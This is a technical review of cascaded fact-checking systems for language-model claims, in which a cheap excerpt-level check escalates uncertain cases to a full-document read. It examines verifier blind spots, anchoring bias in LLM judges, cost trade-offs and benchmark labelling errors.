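They first kept GPT-4o mini as the verifier and varied the student on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The blind-spot rate rose from 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.17) for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 (0.44 to 0.66) for one with 14 billion. Between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the differences were within the noise.

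Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger students making subtler mistakes. Another possible reason is that stronger students fail mainly on harder problems, where the verifier is less reliable. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that more wrong answers reached users, because stronger students make fewer mistakes.

Iyengar found a similar pattern in programming. The share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests rose from 1.5% for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar also compared two models using 19 verifiers that gave scores instead of a pass or fail. With 16 of them, the stronger model had more wrong answers above a fixed threshold. The pattern disappeared once Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed. A change in the model that writes the claims is therefore another reason to recalibrate an evidence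 check's threshold.

Rajput and colleagues then tested one 7-billion-parameter student with different verifiers on 200 harder problems. The blind-spot rate was 0.42 with GPT-4o mini and between 0.05 and 0.09 with the stronger GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. However, GPT-4.1 escalated 46% of the problems, although the student was wrong on only 39%. The researchers conclude that a strong verifier removes the blind spot but loses the cost saving.

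That conclusion depends on the student as well as the verifier. Even a perfect verifier would have escalated 39% of the problems, because the student got that many wrong. The reported rates imply that GPT-4.1 escalated about 37% of the problems correctly and another 9% unnecessarily, so most of the escalation cost came from the weak student. The verifier also had to read every solution, so using a stronger one made the first stage more expensive too.

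The researchers repeatedly retrained the 7-billion-parameter student on the teacher's replacements for answers that GPT-4o mini had rejected. They hoped the student would improve and need fewer escalations, but it got worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. Without retraining, the true rate stayed near 13%.

The monitor missed the decline because it relied on the verifier that had accepted the wrong answers. The invented system with 10,000 excerpts would have the same problem. Its records would show the 180 misleading excerpts found by the full read and none among the accepted claims. An operator who counted only those 180 would estimate that 1.8% of the excerpts are misleading, when the true share is 5%.

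Rajput and colleagues also argue that even successful retraining would leave many accepted errors in place, since the student receives corrections only for rejected answers. They could not test this with language models, because retraining harmed every student they tried. In a simulation where the student improved, the true error rate settled at about 25%, compared with 4.6% on the monitor. The simulation's design made some lasting error almost inevitable, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice.

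Each retraining run used a single random seed, so another seed could produce a different error curve. The comparisons of students and verifiers don't have this problem because they involved no training, but some are based on fewer than 80 wrong answers.

The study also differs from checking text excerpts because its mathematics verifier had the whole problem and solution. A better verifier could therefore find the error, and the stronger ones usually did. When an excerpt is misleading, the error isn't visible in the excerpt itself, so a stronger model that reads only the excerpt can't find it. The study's blind-spot rates therefore can't be used to estimate the rates for excerpts, but the monitoring problem arises in any system that measures its errors with the same check that missed them.

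### Clues that context is missing

Excerpts often contain clues about the surrounding text, which is the strongest objection to this pessimistic view. "This reduction" refers to an earlier sentence, "however" suggests a contrast, and "in the second group" implies that there was a first. Even "The drug cut relapses by 40%" doesn't specify which patients the figure covers. A check that recognises such clues can assign lower confidence to the kinds of excerpt that often mislead, although it still gives identical excerpts the same score even when their contexts differ.

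In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether fact-checking models detect missing information. They removed sentences or phrases from evidence that had been sufficient, and human annotators judged whether what remained was still enough. The three models, all small by current standards, were best at detecting missing dates, at 63%, and worst at detecting missing adverbial modifiers, at 21%.

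The researchers selected 1,000 cases for each possible pattern of agreement between the models:

| Verdicts of the three models | Cases | Evidence was insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All judged it sufficient | 1,000 | 430 |
| They disagreed | 1,000 | 823 |
| All judged it insufficient | 1,000 | 972 |

A gate that escalated every case except those in the first row would escalate 1,795 of the 2,225 insufficient cases, or 81%. That is a useful signal, although the researchers chose the equal group sizes, which would differ in practice. The other 430 cases would pass with all three models in agreement. Training on examples with deliberate omissions also helped, raising one model's F1 on one dataset from 58.2 to 75.0.

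Misleading excerpts are probably harder to detect than these cases. When the annotators judged the evidence insufficient, the remaining text no longer established the claim, so a model could compare the text with the claim and notice a missing date or name. A misleading excerpt contains everything the claim asserts, so the clue has to come from something the claim doesn't mention, such as a restriction to younger patients.

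*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) offers some evidence that models respond more to obvious gaps than to unsupported information. The experiment added invented premises to the questions in math problems. Some premises were useless, such as a person's birthplace, while others supplied a missing number, such as a price. Four models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say the question was unanswerable when the premise supplied a missing number. The instructions did not tell the models to reject invented premises, so they may have reasonably treated the number as given.

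In a second test, models passed 78% to 99% of worked solutions from which Madiraju had deleted a necessary step. Not all of these passes were mistakes, because the models were asked only whether the answer followed, and a reader could sometimes infer the missing step. Still, the models rarely treated an omission as a reason for doubt.

More capable models may not be more cautious. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites work by Joren and colleagues in which large models tended to answer rather than abstain when the context was insufficient. Small models sometimes abstained or made mistakes even with enough context. A small local check might therefore escalate more of the doubtful excerpts than a large one would, but also many sound ones.

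Suppose that, in the invented case, 120 of the 300 accepted misleading excerpts contain a recognisable clue, as do 1,000 of the 7,000 sound ones. Escalating all of these adds 1,120 full reads and raises recall from 36% to 58%. Raising the threshold enough to add the same number of reads would increase recall only to 44%, assuming the misleading excerpts are spread evenly. The gate would still accept the other 180 misleading excerpts, which contain no clue.

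## Does the full read correct the excerpts that reach it?

In the invented system with 10,000 excerpts, the full read was assumed to catch 90% of the misleading excerpts it received. If it caught only half of them, the whole system's recall would be 20% instead of 36%.

To reverse a wrong acceptance, the model has to find the sentence that restricts the excerpt and give that sentence more weight than the excerpt. It can miss the sentence in a long text, be biased by the first verdict, or repeat the local check's misreading.

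### When the missing sentence is in view

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a passage with the correct answer cancels the effect of a misleading one. It used 959 multiple-choice questions, some about the minimum wage in a US state on a given date. The researchers wrote three passages for each question. The first gives the correct answer. The second is true but out of scope, for example because it gives the wage in a different year. The third falsely gives that other year's wage for the date in question.

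Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions. The table shows how often they switched to the wrong answer, counting only questions they had answered correctly without any passage.

| Passages shown | With the out-of-scope passage | With the false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct passage first, then the misleading one | 0.5% | 3.9% |
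| Misleading passage first, then the correct one | 1.4% | 38.1% |

A misleading excerpt resembles the out-of-scope passage in that both are accurate and neither contradicts the correct text, so the model only has to work out which statement applies. This suggests that expanding the context would usually undo the harm, provided the added text includes the restriction. It also suggests that placing the excerpt before the document in the prompt does little damage unless the excerpt is false.

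However, the test was easier than a full read. The correct passage was a single statement that directly answered the question, and the models didn't have to search for it. They also already knew the answer, so the passage only had to confirm it. A model checking a claim about an obscure company filing wouldn't already know the answer. The out-of-scope passages also included the year or place they applied to, whereas "The drug cut relapses by 40%" doesn't show which patients it covers.

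Instructing the models to use only passages that applied to the question worked less well than giving them the right passage. When they had only the out-of-scope passage, the instruction reduced wrong answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, but mostly because the models abstained 77.9% of the time instead of 12.2%. With only the correct passage, the instruction also reduced right answers, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

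### When the sentence is far away

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) measured how well five open models use evidence inside a longer text. They gave the models a claim and all the evidence needed to judge it, placed the evidence at 11 different positions in contexts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and filled the rest with a Wikipedia article about llamas. Accuracy generally fell as the context grew, and was lower when the evidence was in the middle than near either end.

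Some of the losses were large. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83% to 84% at every context length when the evidence came first. When the evidence was 70% of the way through, the model scored 83% in the shortest context but only 64% at 8,192 tokens. It scored 62% with no evidence, so the evidence barely helped at that length. Qwen3-32B never fell below 77% with the evidence at the same position, and it did best in the longest context.

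A real document is probably harder to search than this test suggests because, unlike an article about llamas, it contains many passages that resemble the claim. The researchers also kept all the evidence in one block, whereas in a trial report the headline result and its restriction may be ten pages apart.

The effect of text length on accuracy varies between models. *LC-Eval* (2025) measures how accurately models verify English claims against texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. On its sentence-level measure, GPT-4o scored 82.9% in the shortest band and 79.9% in the longest, while Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 65.1% to 56.9%. Qwen2.5-14B stayed between 79% and 84% with no clear trend. None of these is a current frontier model.

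Training on longer documents can help a weak model. In *SynClaimEval* (2025), training on source texts of up to 16,000 tokens improved a Llama model but worsened a Qwen model that had started out better.

Some evidence also favours reading more. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes a competition entry that gave a 14-billion-parameter model up to 60,000 characters of source text at once. The entry beat a baseline that processed its sources sentence by sentence. Its developers mainly credit the larger context, but they base this on their experience rather than a controlled comparison, and they note that their newer model may also have helped.

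### A full read of every claim

RT4CHART, the ungated method by Yu and colleagues, is the closest published test of a full read that follows a local check. GPT-4o mini first compares each claim with overlapping chunks of 25 sentences and labels it entailed, contradicted or baseless (no evidence either way). The local label is "contradicted" if any chunk contradicts the claim, and otherwise "entailed" if any chunk entails it.

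The same model then judges the claim against all the retrieved text, with a prompt that depends on the local label:

- For a baseless claim, the model searches the text from scratch, in case the evidence is spread over several chunks.
- For an entailed claim, it receives the supporting chunk as a hint about where to look, and checks whether the surrounding text overrides it.
- For a contradicted claim, it receives the contradicting chunk and checks whether the surrounding text resolves the conflict.

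The method flags an answer as hallucinated if it ends up labelling any of the answer's claims as contradicted or baseless. Yu and colleagues ran it with and without the second step on 408 answers from RAGTruth++ and 2,675 from RAGTruth-Enhance, their relabelled version of an older benchmark. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated.

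| Test set | Steps | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | Local only | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| RAGTruth++ | Local and full | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Local only | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Local and full | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |

Recall rose on both sets, but so did the number of false alarms. These figures imply that, for every 100 hallucinated answers in RAGTruth++, the full read found about six more and added about two false alarms. In RAGTruth-Enhance, it found about four more and added about five false alarms. F1 therefore improved on RAGTruth++ and stayed the same on RAGTruth-Enhance.

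With the full read, recall rose but precision fell on both sets. An answer with any contradicted or baseless claim after the local step was already flagged, so a newly flagged answer must contain a claim that the local step had accepted and the full read overturned. Some of the new flags were false alarms, so the full read also overturned some correct acceptances. Yu and colleagues suggest that the full read helps most when the evidence for a claim is spread over several chunks. That would change baseless claims to entailed ones and raise precision by removing false alarms, but it would not explain the rise in recall.

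The paper does not report how many locally entailed claims the full read overturned, or how many of those reversals were correct. These counts matter most for a gated design and would be easy to get, since the method gives every claim both a local label and a full-read label.

The answer-level results allow a rough estimate. The local step missed 34.5% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth++, and the full read reduced this to 28.2%, recovering about 18% of the misses. In RAGTruth-Enhance, it recovered about 33%. These are net figures for errors of every kind, so they don't measure recall on misleading excerpts, but they are well below the 90% assumed in the invented system.

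Many of the remaining misses probably occurred because GPT-4o mini misread the text in both steps. Replacing it with GLM-4.7 throughout raised recall on RAGTruth++ from 0.718 to 0.983 with the same source text, while precision fell only from 0.845 to 0.808. Most of the missed errors were therefore detectable in text that GPT-4o mini had read. On RAGTruth-Enhance, the same replacement raised recall to 0.992 but lowered precision from 0.781 to 0.663 and F1 from 0.845 to 0.795.

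One known weakness of RT4CHART is that it may treat a cautious statement in the source as support for a firm claim. Reading more context may not fix this, because the chunk already contained the cautious wording. A different model in the second stage could help, but different models can make the same errors, as JEV and GPT-6 Astra did where JEV was most confident.

A full read on its own scored slightly below the local step on both recall and F1. GPT-4o mini judged each RAGTruth++ answer in a single pass over the whole context, with a recall of 0.630 and an F1 of 0.727. The longer context may not be the cause, because the model also had to judge the whole answer at once instead of claim by claim.

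The "full context" in these tests was the retrieved text, often dozens of sentences, not the complete source documents. With chunks of 25 sentences, the local step already covered much of it. Going from one sentence to a long report would give the second stage more new information, but also more text to search.

The method cost $27.93 for the 2,675 answers in RAGTruth-Enhance, or about one cent each. Yu and colleagues do not break this cost down between the two steps, so the total can't show how much a gate would have saved.

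### Showing or hiding the first verdict

RT4CHART's second step receives the chunk that decided the first step's verdict, along with a prompt chosen to match that verdict. Yu and colleagues did not test the second step without these hints. Experiments on other tasks suggest that an earlier finding can strongly influence a model, even when the same prompt contains evidence against that finding.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to review answers that cited internet standards. Each model read the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited standard and a newer one. In 24 cases, the newer standard had replaced the cited one, but a record supplied with the texts did not mention the replacement. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each model caught.

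| Model | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Same record, labelled as an unverified note | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every model caught fewer errors when it saw the record, and most of the missed answers passed without comment. Labelling the record as unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the catches for three of the four models, but it also brought back false alarms. Of 48 standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 when it read only the texts, none when it also saw the "in force" record, and 10 when that record was labelled unverified. Shah and colleagues point out that this looks more like the models ignoring the record again than using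 it better.

The reply format also mattered for one model, Gemini, which reported a conflict between the record and the texts in 14 of the 24 cases when the researchers allowed that reply. The other models rarely or never did. A full read could include the same option with almost no extra work.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with scores. Eight models rated 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after seeing an earlier score the researchers had picked at random below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight gave lower ratings when they saw the earlier score, and the share of texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed fell by 22 percentage points. In a classification task with human labels, seeing a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgments into errors.

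A warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce its overall effect in this study, although it improved accuracy on the classification task. Probes of two models suggested that the presence of an earlier score mattered more than its value. A low confidence, such as 0.6, may therefore not stop the first verdict from influencing the second.

Showing the first verdict to the second stage can help when the verdict is right. With a correct record, three of Shah and colleagues' models caught all 48 replaced standards and the fourth caught 47, and false alarms fell. But a gate escalates the least certain verdicts, so there is less to gain from showing them. Showing them is riskier for misleading excerpts, because the escalated verdict will usually be a low-confidence "supported", which pushes the second stage towards the wrong answer. These experiments used records and scores, not a local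 check's verdicts, so the size of the effect in a gated system is unknown, but on this evidence hiding the verdict is the safer default.

A system can hide the claim and the excerpt, as well as the verdict, from the model that does the full read. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a three-stage check for answers about medical images. The first stage compares two possible answers and identifies what to look for. The second examines the image without access to either answer, and the third matches the second stage's observations to the answers without information about which answer is under review. In the drug example, the first stage could turn the claim into the question "In which patients did the drug cut relapses?". A model would answer it from the report without seeing the claim or the excerpt, and a final step would compare that answer with the claim.

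People who label documents to calibrate a gate should also do so without first seeing the local verdict. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes written by AI, counts a doctor's judgment as a measurement if the machine's verdict was hidden, but counts agreement with a verdict shown on the screen only as an endorsement.

### Checking every claim at several context sizes

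HallDetect does without a gate and searches the whole document for every claim. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, divide each document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping chunks. A small entailment model with 435 million parameters compares the claim with each of them, so a claim needs at most 31 passes. Its score is

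highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

The highest entailment probability and the highest contradiction probability can come from different chunks. In the drug example, the chunk with the first sentence might give an entailment probability of 0.97. If another chunk says that the drug did no better than placebo across all patients, the contradiction probability might be 0.95, and the score would be 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02. The method can therefore catch a misleading excerpt that the local check would confidently accept.

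The full read can correct a misleading excerpt only if some chunk appears to contradict the claim. The excerpt still supplies the highest entailment value, and a low value for the whole document can't reduce it. If a restriction elsewhere in the document makes the claim doubtful without appearing to contradict it, the score may stay high.

A weak claim can also go unflagged in a long answer. HallDetect flags an answer if any claim scores zero or less, or if 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores is at least 0.5. An answer whose only claim scored 0.02 would get 0.98 on the second test and be flagged. With nine other claims that each scored 0.9, the result would be about 0.38, and the answer would pass.

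The researchers tested HallDetect with three language models, which they used only to split answers into claims. The table compares the range of results across these models with the result of applying the same entailment model once to the whole document and whole answer.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of one whole-document check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (QAGS-CNN/DM) | 0.580–0.643 | 0.961–1.000 | 0.734–0.771 | 0.638 |
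| Dialogue summaries (TofuEval) | 0.209–0.224 | 0.818–0.947 | 0.333–0.362 | 0.286 |
| Altered summaries (FalseSum) | 0.533–0.623 | 0.864–0.952 | 0.678–0.731 | 0.465 |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 0.305–0.512 | 0.893–0.980 | 0.455–0.672 | 0.429 |

HallDetect found most of the hallucinated answers but raised many false alarms. On the dialogue summaries, nearly four in five of its flags were wrong. On the biomedical questions, simpler similarity measures sometimes matched or beat it. Unlike HallDetect, the whole-document check doesn't split the answer into claims, and it also uses chunks of a different size. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which change produced the improvement.

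They did not measure running times either. The limit of 31 passes holds for any document length, but the chunks grow with the document. Each of the five divisions covers the whole text, so checking one claim against a 10,000-token document means processing about 50,000 tokens, though with a very small model. The software also cuts off the end of any chunk that is too long for the entailment model. In a 300-page filing, even one sixteenth of the text is almost 19 pages, so a restriction near the end of such a chunk might never reach the model.

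## How much does selective expansion save, and how should it be tested?

Every excerpt gets a local check and only the escalated ones get a full read, so the average cost is

cost per excerpt = local check + escalation share × full read

The hypothetical system escalates 27% of its 10,000 excerpts to a full read. If a local check takes 1 unit of work and a full read takes 20, the system uses an average of 1 + 0.27 × 20 = 6.4 units per excerpt. Skipping the local check and reading the full document every time would use 20 units per excerpt, so selective expansion saves 68%.

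The saving shrinks when the two stages are closer in price. If a full read costs only twice as much as a local check, the cascade averages 1.54 units against 2, a saving of 23%, and it costs more than reading everything in full once it escalates more than half of the excerpts. The cascade therefore saves little on short documents, or when it escalates a large share of cases. The DeepHalluBench verifier escalates about 60% of claims, so it can't avoid more than about 40% of its judge's work, however cheap its first stage is.

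### Document length, caching and delay

The 20 units are an average over all documents, and the escalated documents may be longer than average. If they are twice the average length, the cascade uses 1 + 0.27 × 40 = 11.8 units and the saving falls to 41%. Figures from do Rosario and Atef show a mild form of this effect. When their cascade sent the least confident 44.2% of claims to the stronger model, it cost $4.56 per thousand claims. By the formula, sending the same share of average claims would have cost about $4.00. The stronger model replied with only about ten tokens per claim, so the extra cost probably came from longer evidence.

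Caching can reduce the saving much more. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so when several excerpts come from one document, rereading it can cost less than reading it the first time. Suppose each document supplies five excerpts and the gate escalates each with an independent probability of 27%. The model then reads 79% of the documents in full at least once. The table gives the average cost per excerpt.

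| Price of repeated reads | With the gate | Reading everything |
|---|---|---|
| Every read costs 20 units | 6.4 | 20 |
| Later reads of the same document cost a tenth | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| One read checks all the claims sent to it | 4.2 | 4.0 |

In the last row, the gate uses more compute than reading everything, because it still runs five local checks and skips only a fifth of the documents. It would use less if the doubtful excerpts came mostly from the same few documents.

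*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) tested the method in the last row on summaries of interviews and council meetings. Having GPT-4 check all the sentences of a summary in one call cut the cost of the test set from $16.70 to $6.72 and changed accuracy by less than a point. The method saves almost nothing when each claim has its own retrieved evidence.

A gate also saves less time than money. An answer with ten claims is complete only when the slowest check has finished. If 27% of checks escalated, independently of one another, 96% of such answers would wait for at least one full read. Those answers would take longer than if the system had read every document in full from the start, because each full read begins only after a local check. Starting both stages together would remove this delay, but it would also remove the saving in compute.

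### A cascade tested on 495 claims

Do Rosario and Atef's study gives the most detailed public account of what a gate saves when checking claims against evidence. Both work at CustomGPT.ai, which do Rosario founded and whose product includes claim verification. Their cascade uses JEV, a cheap model sold by TypeSafe AI, and GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model sold by OpenAI. CustomGPT.ai pays both vendors for access. Do Rosario and Atef state that neither vendor had any input into the study, and they released their predictions, prompts and code.

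Both models judged the same 495 claims, 45 from each of the 11 datasets in the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. Human annotators labelled 297 as supported and 198 as unsupported. The false-acceptance rate is the share of the 198 unsupported claims that a system judged to be supported.

| System | Balanced accuracy | False-acceptance rate | Claims escalated | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 73.27% | 23.23% | None | $0.05 |
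| Cascade | 74.10% | 19.22% | 29.9% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.83% | 14.14% | All | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra with more reasoning | 74.11% | 13.13% | All | $10.70 |
| Cascade that escalates exactly JEV's errors | 82.91% | 12.12% | 20.2% | $1.60 |

The method in the last row requires knowing the right answers in advance, so its result is only an upper limit. The differences in balanced accuracy among the other rows could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for JEV's balanced accuracy minus Astra's runs from −5.6 to 4.5 points.

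The cascade cost about a third as much as Astra alone, and their accuracies were not distinguishable in this sample. But the cascade cost 61 times as much as JEV alone and gained only 0.83 points in balanced accuracy, with an interval from −3.36 to 4.86. There was therefore no clear reason to escalate anything on that measure.

### Why balanced accuracy can hide a permissive check

Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a check accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A check that accepts claims more readily raises the first share and lowers the second, so the average may barely change. The results for the two models show this when all 495 claims are counted together.

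| Model | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 243 of 297 (81.8%) | 46 of 198 (23.2%) | 79.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 218 of 297 (73.4%) | 28 of 198 (14.1%) | 79.6% |

JEV accepted 18 more unsupported claims than Astra, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It also accepted 25 more supported claims, so its balanced accuracy was almost the same.

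The headline scores in the earlier table are lower because they give each of the 11 datasets equal weight. This makes them unstable, since one dataset has only four unsupported claims in the sample. Changing the verdict on one of those four would move the headline score by 1.1 points, twice the gap between the models.

Errors on misleading excerpts are even easier to overlook. If a tenth of the unsupported claims in a test come with misleading excerpts, a check that accepts all of those claims loses only five points of balanced accuracy.

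### Did confidence choose the right claims?

JEV's probabilities separated supported claims from unsupported ones well (AUROC 0.868). A gate depends instead on selective AUROC, which was only 0.722. JEV's confidence was 1.00, to two decimal places, on 112 claims, and it was wrong on ten of them. No threshold could have escalated those ten without escalating every claim.

To find out what the confidence score contributed, do Rosario and Atef compared the gate with escalating claims at random. With 30.9% of claims escalated, the gate scored 74.01% and cost $2.94 per thousand claims, while random escalation scored 73.36% and cost $2.81. The gate led by 0.65 to 2.51 points at all six shares they tried. Only one of these leads fell outside the range that random escalation produced, at the share that had looked best on the same data. They conclude that the saving came from how many claims the cascade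 escalated, not from which ones.

Both models had a balanced accuracy of about 73.5%, so almost any mixture of their verdicts, including random escalation, would score about the same. The false-acceptance rate is a better test because the models differ on it. Based on the two models' own rates, randomly escalating 30.9% of claims would give an expected false-acceptance rate of 20.4%, compared with 19.2% for the gate. When 64.8% of claims are escalated, the expected rate is 17.3% for random escalation and the gate's rate was 13.6%, a difference of about seven claims out of 198. Confidence seems to have helped the gate find false acceptances, but the numbers are small.

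The threshold was also uncertain. The 74.10% in the table comes from cross-fitting. When the researchers instead chose the threshold on the same 495 claims they scored, the cascade reached 75.82% and escalated only 17.2% of claims, at $1.62 per thousand claims. The extra 1.72 points and most of the extra saving came from tuning on the test data.

Across 1,000 cross-fitting runs, the procedure chose a threshold of 0.80 in 669 runs and the highest available threshold in 253. On the full sample, the 0.80 threshold escalates 17.2% of claims and the highest escalates 64.8%. The reported share of 29.9% is an average over very different settings, and no single threshold in the study would produce it.

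### What carries over to a full read

Both models read the same evidence, and the labels record only whether that evidence supports the claim. The results therefore don't show how many misleading excerpts a gate that can trigger a full read would catch.

The costs would also differ. Do Rosario and Atef multiplied measured token counts by list prices from 20 September 2026, without caching. They assembled the cascade afterwards from stored verdicts, so the figures leave out retries and the second network call. They did not compare delays. The longest input was about 13,000 tokens, well within both models' limits, so the results are weak evidence about company filings or other very long documents.

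Small changes in the set-up could reverse the ranking. In an early version, JEV's instructions listed wrong names as a reason to reject a claim, but Astra's did not. Astra scored 73.06% in that version, just below JEV. After the researchers corrected Astra's instructions, it scored 73.83%, just above JEV. They also ran an open model, MiniCheck, to check their software. It scored 61.6%, far below its published 75.0% on another part of the benchmark, so they excluded MiniCheck and don't claim that the rest of the software is sound.

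### A fair test of selective expansion

Testing this design requires two labels for each excerpt, given by different annotators. One sees only the claim and the excerpt, and decides whether the excerpt entails the claim. The other reads the full document and decides whether it supports the claim. If one person gave both labels, something they read elsewhere in the document, such as a restriction on page ten, could influence their judgment of the excerpt.

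Testing requires both excerpt labels and document labels. A confident false acceptance counts as correct if only excerpt labels are used. With document labels alone, misleading excerpts are grouped with claims that the excerpt plainly doesn't support. A local check can reject those claims, so a system could score well by catching the easy cases.

The tester should run both stages on every excerpt, including those the gate would accept, and store the results. This let Do Rosario and Atef test any threshold for their two models without calling the models again. The tester can then use the stored results to plot recall on misleading excerpts against the share of excerpts escalated. The table shows points on this curve for the invented system, where 500 of the 10,000 excerpts are misleading and the full read catches 90% of the misleading excerpts it receives. These points are based on the assumption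 that the local check alone would accept all 500.

| Policy | Full reads | Cost per excerpt | Recall on misleading excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Random escalation | 2,700 | 6.4 | 24% |
| Gate | 2,700 | 6.4 | 36% |
| Escalating exactly the misleading excerpts | 500 | 2 | 90% |
| Full expansion | 10,000 | 20 | 90% |

Expanding cases at random improves performance in a straight line from no expansion to full expansion, so the value of the confidence score is the height of the gate's curve above that line, which is 12 points here. Comparing the gate only with no expansion would overstate that value as 36 points, because random expansion at the same rate would gain 24 of them.

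The test needs enough misleading excerpts to distinguish the gate from random choice. The hypothetical gate escalates 40% of misleading excerpts and 27% of all excerpts, so random choice at the same overall rate would be expected to escalate 27% of the misleading ones. With 50 misleading excerpts, the 95% interval around the 40% would run from about 26% to 54%, which includes 27%. With 100, it would run from about 30% to 50%, which excludes it. If 5% of excerpts are misleading, finding 100 means labelling about 2,000 excerpts and their documents.

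A system can also raise recall by rejecting everything, so each point on the curve should include the share of sound excerpts that the system wrongly rejects. Full expansion may look worse by this measure, as the false alarms in the tests of RT4CHART suggest.

If the full read uses a stronger model, the tester should also run that model on the excerpts alone. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether an improvement came from the better model or the extra text. On misleading excerpts, the extra text should account for nearly all of the improvement.

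### Datasets that come close

LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues assembled from earlier datasets, has one human label for each pair of claim and document, but none for shorter excerpts. Average document length ranges from about 100 words in some parts of the benchmark to almost 1,900 in others. Tang and colleagues say the claims don't require combining widely separated evidence, so the benchmark would seldom test whether reading the full document reveals a restriction far from the excerpt.

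RAGTruth labels the parts of an answer that the retrieved text doesn't support, but its original annotators missed many of them. In the 408 answers that became RAGTruth++, a second annotation raised the number of unsupported passages from 86 to 865. For RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues used a language model to flag 1,546 answers whose labels looked doubtful, and two of the researchers reviewed each answer. They found at least one unsupported passage in 676 answers that originally had none labeled. The labels in all three versions are based on the whole retrieved text, so these datasets too lack labels for single excerpts.

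RAGTruth-Enhance records which sentences in the source refute a contradicted claim. A researcher could make excerpts that leave out those sentences and ask annotators whether each excerpt entails the claim. If they say it does, the excerpt would be misleading, and the researcher would know where in the source to find the missing text.

RAGuard uses "misleading" in a different sense. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates and 16,331 related documents from Reddit. They labelled a document misleading if GPT-4 judged the claim wrongly after reading it, and 1,812 documents met that test. The label depends on one model's errors and on whether the claim is true, not on whether a passage misrepresents its source. Reading the full Reddit post would not help when the post misleads the model even as a whole.

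The nearest match is *AmbiFC* (2021), a set of claims rewritten from search queries, with evidence labels for both single sentences and whole sections of Wikipedia articles. If a sentence supports a claim but its section doesn't, the sentence may be a misleading excerpt. But the sentence labels can serve as excerpt labels only if the annotators judged each sentence without using the rest of the section. A section label also wouldn't reflect a restriction elsewhere in the article.

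Researchers could also create test cases by deleting text. To train their models, Tang and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from news articles and used GPT-4 to determine whether each shortened text still supported a claim. That procedure finds sentences whose removal leaves the claim unsupported. A test of misleading excerpts needs the reverse, a document that doesn't support the claim until someone removes a sentence. People would have to check the labels, because in a sample of 80 of Tang and colleagues' training examples, the automatic labels matched the annotators' agreed verdict only about 79% of the time. Such cases could measure recall, but not how often misleading excerpts occur in practice.

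### Errors in the labels

Even datasets with human labels contain enough errors to affect a comparison. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. They found 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models.

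Many of the faults were in claims labelled as unsupported. In one set of news summaries, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21, and the number of supported claims rose from 47 to 62. Some of the 46 false acceptances counted by do Rosario and Atef for JEV, and some of Astra's 28, may therefore be correct verdicts.

Automatic checks can't simply replace the annotators. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that these checks inconsistently misjudge systems' overall accuracy, which makes them unreliable for comparing systems. It also cites earlier work that traced many of the checks' errors to human annotators having information the checks lacked. An excerpt check scored against document labels has the same disadvantage, because it sees only part of the text the labels are based on.

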